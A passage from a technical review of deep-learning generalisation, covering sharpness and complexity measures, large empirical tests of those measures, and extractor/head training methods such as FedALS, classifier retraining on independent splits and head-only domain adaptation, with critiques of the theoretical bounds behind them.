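Restricting the inputs helps more. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute an upper bound on the constant only within a ball around a chosen input. In a small ball, many ReLUs are certain to stay on or off, which narrows the range of possible slopes. As the ball shrinks, the upper bound approaches the slope at its centre. The method also works on any run of consecutive layers, so it can give an extractor and a head separate upper bounds. Their tests on small networks used inputs of five numbers and up to 25 layers of 60 units. For a generalisation bound, the balls would also have to contain the new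 images, whose locations are not known in advance.

### Estimating sharpness

For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, the formula of Taleghani and colleagues gives the exact trace of the Hessian in a single pass over the training images. The Hessian of a ResNet-18's extractor has about $1.2\times10^{14}$ entries and would fill nearly 500 terabytes. Software can still multiply this Hessian $H$ by a vector $z$ without storing $H$, by differentiating the gradient in the direction $z$. Each product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient.

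Hutchinson's method estimates the trace from these products. Fill $z$ with independent random signs and compute $z^\top Hz$. Since $z_i^2=1$ and $z_iz_j$ averages to zero for $i\ne j$,

$$\mathbb E\,z^\top Hz=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\mathbb E[z_iz_j]=\sum_iH_{ii}=\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

For the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the four possible choices of signs give 7, 3, 3 and 7, which average to the trace, 5. At a minimum of the loss, the standard error after 100 draws is at most about 14% of the trace. Using random signs for the extractor's weights and zeros for the head's estimates the trace for the extractor alone, and the reverse estimates the trace for the head.

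Lanczos iteration approximates the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the largest curvature in any direction. It starts with a random unit vector $q_1$, computes $Hq_1$, subtracts the component along $q_1$ and scales the rest to length 1 to obtain $q_2$. It repeats this process, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After $k$ steps, the numbers $q_i^\top Hq_j$ form a $k\times k$ matrix whose only nonzero entries lie on the diagonal and next to it. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix approximates that of $H$ from below, often closely after a few dozen steps. The power method also works, but it keeps only the latest vector and usually needs more steps.

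Even a perfect calculation depends on three choices, the first of which is the size of the perturbation. Suppose the loss in one weight is the ripple $0.001(1-\cos100w)$. Its curvature at zero is 10, but its maximum is only 0.002. The bowl $w^2/2$ has a curvature of 1 but reaches 0.125 at $w=0.5$. The ripple is therefore ten times sharper when measured by curvature, but the bowl is sharper when measured by the rise in loss under perturbations of up to 0.5. Larger perturbations can also detect the jumps in slope at ReLUs that second derivatives miss.

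The estimates also depend on the batch of images. The trace estimated on a random batch is correct on average, but the largest eigenvalue tends to be too high. For example, if one image has the Hessian $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and another $\mathrm{diag}(0,2)$, each has a largest eigenvalue of 2, while their average has a largest eigenvalue of 1. Batch normalisation also makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, because during training it rescales the features by averages over the batch.

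The third choice is how to handle weight scale. Cheng and colleagues multiply row $i$ of the Hessian by $|w_i|$ and column $j$ by $|w_j|$ before computing the trace or largest eigenvalue, which removes the effect of rescaling layers. In the two-weight network, each diagonal entry then equals that weight's relative flatness, 36.

### Bias in estimates of dimension and information

Estimates of intrinsic dimension and mutual information can have large biases that more careful computation doesn't remove. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension rely on the neighbours being close, but among 500 points in a 20-dimensional ball, the 100 nearest the centre extend about 92% of the way to the edge. The edge biases the estimate downwards, while a little noise in every feature biases it upwards. The simplest estimate of mutual information counts how often each pair of values occurs. With $a$ and $b$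 possible values and $n$ samples, chance coincidences add about $(a-1)(b-1)/(2n)$ nats. Two unrelated variables with 100 values each therefore appear to share about 1 nat after 5,000 samples. For two variables with ten values each, such as predicted and true classes, the bias after 50,000 samples is only 0.0008 nats. The head is again easier to measure because it has few outputs, whereas a list of 512 features may never occur twice. Gholami and Seferoglu avoid such estimates by tuning the ratio of the two parts' complexities as a training setting.

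### A large test of forty measures

An accurately estimated measure may still predict generalisation poorly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test, covering more than 40 measures. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Repeated runs and a second image dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

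The first score is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But a measure can score well merely by reflecting one setting. For example, a measure that recorded the depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have $\tau=0.36$. The second score, $\Psi$, therefore compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth measure has $\Psi=0.11$.

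| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Score when only depth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| PAC-Bayes with Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
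| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The spectral-norm bound did worse than chance for all seven settings. Deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger products of norms, and stronger dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the norms. The sharpness measures did best. Worst-case sharpness, measured relative to the size of the weights, had a slightly higher $\Psi$ than the true gap with a little noise added.

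The third score is based on how much a measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two of their settings are already known. The best measure removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty, similar to the true gap with noise of five points, so even the best measure predicts generalisation only roughly. The score ignores the direction of a relationship, so the spectral-norm bound did fairly well by consistently ranking networks in the wrong order.

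All these scores are for whole networks, so a large negative score for the spectral-norm bound doesn't show whether the extractor's norms, the head's norm or their product caused the failure. Depth and width mainly change the extractor, so it is the more likely cause, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Small changes in training

Jiang and colleagues asked whether a measure changes when generalisation does. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) instead asked whether a measure stays the same when generalisation does. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with different optimisers, learning rates and numbers of images.

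With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about $10^5$ for small samples and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, it was about 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall as the sample grew. With Adam's learning rate lowered to 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the sample grew. The test errors barely differed among the three setups.

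The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. It drifted down with gradient descent and up with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, although test error stayed on a similar scale. When Zhang and Louis replaced some labels with wrong ones, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relationship between the path norm and the amount of label noise.

A PAC-Bayes measure that had done well in earlier studies was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. Bounds based on compressing the network had a similar problem, because their KL divergence hardly changed with the number of training images. These bounds were tight largely because the training error after compression was high and already close to the test error.

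Zhang and Louis compared many measures by recording how much each varied among networks with nearly equal test errors and subtracting the variation due to random seeds. The number of parameters hardly varied. Path norms, distances in spectral norm and standard PAC-Bayes measures varied a lot. Low variation alone doesn't make a measure good, since the number of parameters is stable but did worse than chance in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

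Zhang and Louis show that a complexity measure can change even when the function doesn't. In networks with normalisation layers, they match ordinary training with weight decay to a second schedule in which the learning rate grows exponentially. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second can become arbitrarily large. Any measure that grows with the size of the weights will then differ between the runs, although they generalise equally well. Zhang and Louis use this case to answer the objection that a good measure should differ between optimisers because they may find functions of different complexity, even when their test errors match.

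A PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels has been recommended as a benchmark. The bound was higher for harder data and fell along with the error as the number of images grew. But it doesn't depend on how the network was trained, and its calculation treats the network as infinitely wide, a limit in which the extractor learns no features, so it can't explain why one trained extractor generalises better than another.

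### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Many PAC-Bayes measures combine sharpness and complexity in a single formula. Cheng and colleagues test the two without choosing a formula. If one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have a smaller gap in the loss. They call two networks a candidate pair if one is lower on both measures, and a contradictory pair if that network nevertheless has the larger gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is

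$$\frac{\text{number of contradictory pairs}}{\text{number of candidate pairs}}.$$

Suppose networks A, B and C have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and complexity 1, 3 and 2. A forms a candidate pair with each of the others, but B and C don't form one, because B is flatter and C is simpler. If the gaps are 4, 5 and 3, the pair A and C is contradictory and the rate is 50%.

The table gives contradiction rates for two measures of complexity. "Small" means the trace of the rescaled Hessian, and "large" means the average rise in loss after adding noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. The function norm is the size of the network's scores on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average score.

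| Networks | Parameter norm, small | Parameter norm, large | Function norm, small | Function norm, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, no batch norm | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, no batch norm | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, no batch norm | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures mixed | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

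For the ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the larger perturbation reduced the rate from 49.5% to 3.4% and raised the share of the variation in the gap that a linear formula could explain from 21% to 68%. The choice between trace and largest eigenvalue mattered much less than the size of the perturbation. With large perturbations, all four complexity measures, including the product of spectral norms, gave rates of 1.5% to 5.1% for this network, so the low rates are probably due mostly to sharpness.

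The function norm was the most reliable measure to pair with another, especially in mixtures of architectures. But part of its success may come from the scale of the head. Scaling up the head, which made minima look flatter by relative flatness, increases both the function norm and the gap in the loss without changing any prediction. Comparing the norm with gaps in error instead, or holding the scale of the head fixed, would show how much of its success is due to scale.

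The clearest failure is the WideResNet without batch normalisation, where all 16 combinations of sharpness and complexity gave a rate of at least 27%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the two measures would suffice or a third factor is missing. The rate also excludes all pairs in which one network is flatter and the other simpler, so a low rate can reflect only some of the comparisons that people care about.

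### Measures computed on the features

Some predictors come closer to measuring the parts separately. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry in the competition from which Chuang and colleagues took their networks. One of its measures is the Davies–Bouldin index of the features at a chosen layer. For each pair of classes, the index divides the sum of their average spreads by the distance between their centres. If both spreads are 1 and the centres are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.5. The index then takes the largest ratio for each class and averages these over the classes. Multiplying all features by 100 doesn't change the index.

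A second measure is how often the network misclassifies a blend of two training images from the same class. A variant blends the images' features at some layer instead and passes the result through the rest of the network. The scores below, like those for k-variance, describe how informative a measure is about the generalisation gap across networks with similar settings.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, VGG-like | SVHN, network-in-network |
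|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms over margin | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Sharpness | 1.8 | 15.9 |
| Davies–Bouldin index, first layer | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Davies–Bouldin index, third layer from the end | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Errors on blended images | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Errors on blended features, first layer | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| Margin on blended images | 1.1 | 47.3 |

The best measure was different for each collection. The winning entry multiplied the Davies–Bouldin index by the error on blended images. It scored between 9 and 44 on the four final tasks but zero on the CIFAR-10 networks in the table. All the measures take little compute, since 1% of the training images was enough to estimate them reasonably well.

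The score depended heavily on where the network was cut. Moving the Davies–Bouldin index from the first layer to the third from the end raised its CIFAR-10 score from 1.8 to 25.2. But Natekar and Sharma chose the later layer using knowledge of these particular networks. They used the first layer in the general version because it is easier to compare across network designs.

The Davies–Bouldin index depends only on the layers before the cut. The error on blended features also depends on how the layers after the cut respond to small changes in their input, much like the feature robustness of Petzka and colleagues. Together, the two come close to providing separate measures for the extractor and the head. But in the general version the cut comes after the first layer, so the extractor is a single layer and the head is nearly the whole network.

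The studies by Jiang, Zhang and Louis, and Cheng and their colleagues all score whole networks. The contradiction rate could easily test the two parts instead, with a measure of the extractor replacing sharpness and a measure of the head replacing complexity. Rescaling must not change either measure, just as it does not change $R\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ for the head. The networks would need to differ in both their extractors and their heads, for example in the head's depth or weight decay, because the seven settings of Jiang and colleagues apply to the whole network.

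## Training methods built on the imbalance

A training method can treat the extractor and the head differently even if nobody can measure their complexities accurately. The Gaussian-mixture penalty, for example, acts only on the features. Other methods control whether each part trains, how often, or on which data. Their designers justify them with generalisation bounds, but most of the evidence for them is experimental.

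### Averaging the extractor less often

In federated learning, several clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. In each round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging, a server sends the current weights to every client, each client takes $\tau$ steps of gradient descent on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. Sending the weights is the main overhead. A larger $\tau$ reduces it, but also lets the clients' weights diverge if their data differ.

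In FedALS, which Gholami and Seferoglu proposed in 2024, the server averages the heads every $\tau$ steps and the extractors only every $\alpha\tau$ steps.

The argument for this starts with a bound. Suppose there are $N$ clients with equal weight. Let $g_k$ be the expected generalisation gap of the model that client $k$ trains alone. Let $d_k$ be the mismatch, the amount by which the averaged model's loss on client $k$'s training data exceeds that of the client's own model. Let $c$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. After one round, the expected gap of the averaged model is at most the average over clients of

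$$\frac{c}{N^2}\,g_k+\frac{2\sqrt c}{N}\sqrt{d_k\,g_k}.$$

For many rounds, the bound replaces $g_k$, up to constants and logarithms, with

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{|Z|}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\tau},$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the class of networks, $|Z|$ the number of examples that a client uses in one round, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradients and $\mu$ the smallest curvature. With 64 images per step, $|Z|$ is 320 for $\tau=5$ and 3,200 for $\tau=50$, so longer rounds make the first term 3.2 times smaller. They also increase the mismatch $d_k$.

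In slides from 2024, Gholami and Seferoglu add the premise that the head is far less complex than the extractor. The head therefore needs fewer examples per round than the extractor to keep $C/|Z|$ low. They conclude that the server should average the extractor less often than the head.

### Results with five clients

In the journal version, *Differentiated Aggregation to Improve Generalization in Federated Learning*, Gholami and Seferoglu (2025) tested this on a ResNet-20 with five clients. To make the data uneven, they sorted the images by label before dividing them, so each client had only two of the ten classes on CIFAR-10. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives test accuracy for $\tau=5$, and $\alpha=1$ is ordinary federated averaging.

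| $\alpha$ | Steps between averages of the extractor | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Numbers sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 46.5% | 70.1% | 2.34 billion |
| 5 | 25 | 52.0% | 81.1% | 0.47 billion |
| 10 | 50 | 52.2% | 81.2% | 0.24 billion |
| 25 | 125 | 38.1% | 72.0% | 0.10 billion |
| 50 | 250 | 28.5% | 63.8% | 0.05 billion |
| 100 | 500 | 28.2% | 58.4% | 0.03 billion |

With $\alpha=10$, accuracy rises by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 points on SVHN, while communication falls to about a tenth. Each figure is an average over 20 runs, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is about seven times its standard error. Above $\alpha=10$, accuracy collapses, which Gholami and Seferoglu attribute to the growing mismatch between clients. On evenly spread data the method makes little difference, raising accuracy from 87.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and leaving it at 99.1% on MNIST.

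SCAFFOLD, which corrects each client's steps for drift, reached only 45.4% accuracy on the uneven CIFAR-10 data and needs about twice the communication of federated averaging.

However, another table in the same paper casts doubt on the gain in accuracy. This table varies the cut, also with uneven data, $\tau=5$ and $\alpha=10$. The best results are 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 71.1% on SVHN, both with the cut after layer 16. These figures are well below those in the main table and almost the same as for ordinary averaging. A clear advantage remains only on CIFAR-100, at 47.8% against 41.8%. The discrepancy was already in the 2024 version, and the main text of the journal version doesn't explain it.

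A useful control would be to average the whole network every 50 steps. This would need almost the same communication as FedALS with $\alpha=10$, because the head has so few weights. One row in the table of cuts assigns all 20 layers to the extractor and may be this control. Its accuracy was 43.8% on CIFAR-10, three points below the cut after layer 16, but the two were equal on CIFAR-100. The benefit of a separate schedule for the head therefore seems smaller than in the main table.

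### From the federated bound to the schedule

The bound contains one complexity $C$ and one round length $\tau$, both for the whole network. No theorem covers a network whose parts have different round lengths, so the rule for the extractor doesn't follow from the bound. The slides call the rule an "interpretation" of the bound, and the journal version uses the verb "infer".

Taken literally, the interpretation implies that $\alpha$ should equal the extractor's complexity divided by the head's, which makes the ratio $C/|Z|$ the same for both parts. If complexity is measured by number of weights, ResNet-20 cut before its last layer would need an $\alpha$ of about 414, whereas the best values in the experiment were 5 and 10. With the cut after layer 16, the same calculation gives 1.4. Gholami and Seferoglu tune $\alpha$ instead, so the premise implies only that it should be above 1.

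Setting $\alpha$ to 414 would also violate the theorem's assumption that each client draws the examples in a round without replacement. A client with 10,000 images runs out after 156 steps, which limits $\alpha$ to 31 when $\tau=5$.

For training over many rounds, Gholami and Seferoglu define the gap as the difference between the averaged model's expected loss and its loss on the examples from a single round, averaged over the rounds. Longer rounds increase $|Z|$ even if every client sees the same images over the whole run, so the bound may shrink without any change in the final network's gap on all its training data, which is the gap that matters in practice. Gholami and Seferoglu expect their definition to give a more cautious bound because a round has fewer examples than the full data set.

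The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This is false for neural networks. A convex loss can't be higher at the average of two points than at both of them, but in the two-weight network that should output 6, the weights $(2,3)$ and $(200,0.03)$ both fit perfectly and their average outputs about 153. Clients start each round from the same weights and rarely drift this far apart, so averaging can still work well, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

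Even for convex problems, Gholami and Seferoglu overstate what the bound implies. They argue that only the first term matters when data is evenly spread, so averaging over $N$ clients reduces the gap by a factor of $N^2$. Suppose five clients each estimate the mean of the same distribution from $n$ numbers with variance $s^2$, and the loss is half the squared error. The expected gap is $s^2/n$ for each client's own estimate and $s^2/(5n)$ for the averaged estimate, so averaging reduces the gap by a factor of 5, not 25. The second term doesn't vanish, because each client's own estimate still fits its own numbers best.

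The journal version also contains two forms of the theorem for many rounds. The bound proved in the appendix has an extra term $c$ beside $\sqrt{C/|Z|}$, which the main text omits. Since $c$ is at least 1 and doesn't depend on the length of the rounds, adding examples to each round can't bring the appendix bound close to zero.

In the journal version, Gholami and Seferoglu no longer rely on the premise about complexity. They argue instead that the clients' extractors stay more alike than their heads, so longer rounds for the extractor add little mismatch. As evidence, they plot how much each layer's weights differ between clients under ordinary averaging with $\tau=50$, and the early layers differ least. But the paper defines this difference as a sum of squares over weights, and a convolutional layer in the last stage of ResNet-20 has 16 times as many weights as one in the first. If the plot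 uses this definition without adjusting for size, part of the pattern may only reflect layer size.

This argument depends on the purpose of training. Earlier work on personalised federated learning recommends keeping the heads on the clients and never averaging them, because the goal is a separate model for each client's data. FedALS instead trains a single model for all clients.

### Retraining the head on separate data

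An extractor that has memorised its training images can mislead a head trained on the same images. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, address this problem to improve accuracy on rare groups. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of water birds and land birds. Most birds appear against a matching background, and only 56 images show a water bird on land. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but fail on this rare group.

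The method has two phases. The first trains a whole network in the ordinary way on a share $1-p$ of the data. The second freezes the extractor and trains the linear head on the remaining share $p$, using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Only the second phase requires group labels.

With $p=0.3$, the first-phase network correctly classified all 38 water birds on land in its own training data, but only 8 of the 18 in the other part. Its loss on the memorised images is almost zero, so a new head can learn little from them. The head can learn more from the 18 unseen images because the network still makes mistakes on them, and after retraining, it classified all 18 correctly.

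The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. CelebA is a set of portraits labelled by hair colour, MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments contains toxic and harmless online comments.

| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO, whole network | New head, same data | New head, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.8% | 86.0% | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| CelebA | 44.4% | 88.3% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
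| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 67.9% | 77.9% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 70.5% | 67.6% | 68.6% |

Using separate data clearly helped on the first three sets, even though it left the extractor with 30% fewer training examples. The method also matched or beat group DRO on these sets while using group labels for only 30% of the training data. But it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.9% to 90.8%.

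Nguyen and colleagues also compared retraining only the head with retraining the whole network. When they applied group DRO to the whole network in the second phase, using the same separate data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.8%, compared with 90.2% in a matching run that retrained only the head. Retraining only the head also did better on CelebA and MultiNLI, and the two methods tied on CivilComments. They had searched for a suitable regularisation strength for the whole network, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

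They give a generalisation bound for each phase. The bound for the first is a standard norm-based one, with a factor of $(2b)^J$ for $J$ layers whose norms are at most $b$. For the 50 layers of their image network, this factor is about $10^{15}$ even if $b=1$. The bound for the second phase concerns only the head. Suppose there are $G$ groups, group $i$ has $n_i$ examples, the features have length at most $R$ and the head's weight vector has length at most $b$. For the logistic loss, the gap on every group is then at most

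$$\max_i\left[\frac{2bR}{\sqrt{n_i}}+3(\ln2+b)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2G/\delta)}{2n_i}}\right].$$

This requires an extractor that doesn't depend on the second part of the data, which the split guarantees. But the smallest group determines the bound. With 18 examples, four groups, $b=R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 2.4, although the loss of such a head can vary by at most 1.

Nguyen and colleagues call their bounds "most likely not informative" and offer them as suggestions for design. They use the bounds to explain the choice of $p$, because a larger share gives the head more examples from each group but leaves fewer for the extractor. The measured gaps only partly match this explanation. On Waterbirds, the worst-group gap in the loss fell from 0.206 at $p=0.1$ to 0.020 at $p=0.3$ and 0.018 at $p=0.5$. On CelebA, it fell from 0.038 to 0.006 and then rose to 0.076, whereas the head's bound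 keeps falling as the groups grow. A weaker extractor could explain the rise, but no theorem combines the two phases. The accuracy results are the main evidence for the method, and the theory contributes the principle that the head needs data the extractor hasn't seen.

### Adapting only the head to a new domain

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from one source to make good predictions on unlabelled data from another. In VisDA-2017, for instance, the labelled data are 152,000 computer-generated images of twelve kinds of object, and the unlabelled data are 55,000 photographs. Most methods retrain the extractor so that the two sets of images have similar features. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* instead freezes a pretrained extractor, computes all the features once and trains only a linear head.

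The head learns from the labelled images in the usual way. On the unlabelled images, training pushes each prediction towards certainty and the average prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. Without the second aim, the head could put every image in the same class. For two classes, the predictions $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ satisfy both aims, since each is fairly certain and their average is $(0.5,0.5)$. A further penalty keeps predictions stable under random changes to the weights that pool features from different parts of an image.

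The theoretical argument is a PAC-Bayes bound. Let $\hat R_s$ be the error of a randomised head on $n$ labelled source images and $R_t$ its expected error on the new domain. As stated, the theorem is

$$R_t\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\hat R_s+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $1+\chi^2$ is the average, over new images, of how many times likelier each is in the new domain than in the source. The case for adapting only the head is that a frozen extractor adds nothing to the divergence.

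The formula is false because it lacks the square root that PAC-Bayes bounds normally have around the complexity term. Suppose a fixed classifier is wrong on half of the source images, and the new domain consists of exactly the images it gets wrong. Its error there is 100%, and $1+\chi^2=2$. With 10,000 source images, the measured source error is below 49.98% almost half the time, and the formula then gives a bound slightly below 100%. For $\delta=0.05$, the bound should fail at most 5% of the time.

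Restoring the square root gives a valid but weak bound. If photographs are 100 times more likely in the new domain than among the computer-generated images, the first factor is 10. With 152,000 source images, the bound on the error is 75% even if the source error is zero and the head hasn't moved from its reference. The real factor is probably far larger, because the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart.

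The bound also doesn't explain why adaptation helps. The unlabelled images affect it only through $\chi^2$, which training can't change. If the reference distribution $P$ doesn't depend on them, the head that minimises the bound is one trained on the source images alone. But adding the two training objectives for unlabelled images raised the macro-F1 score, a class average that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, from 65.5% to 82.8% on VisDA. A reference distribution built from the unlabelled images could give more probability to heads trained this way, and it would be valid because these images are independent of the labelled sample.

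The experimental evidence is stronger. In *Feature-Space Planes Searcher*, linear heads trained on frozen features with labels from both domains were more accurate than existing adaptation methods on most tasks. These labels aren't available in practice, but the result indicates that the frozen features usually contain enough information. The table compares average accuracies obtained without these labels. Office-Home has 65 classes of household and office objects in four visual styles.

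| Data | Extractor | Source training only | Adapted head | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Office-Home | Vision transformer | 78.7% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| VisDA-2017 | ResNet-101 | 52.4% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| VisDA-2017 | Vision transformer | 67.1% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

Adapting the head alone comes within a point of the best competitor's accuracy on Office-Home and needs much less computation. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* also cites a controlled comparison with wider fine-tuning to support its argument. But on VisDA, where the domains differ more, the best competitors were 2.5 and 3.3 points more accurate. With the vision transformer, the best competitor was MIC, which also trains the extractor.
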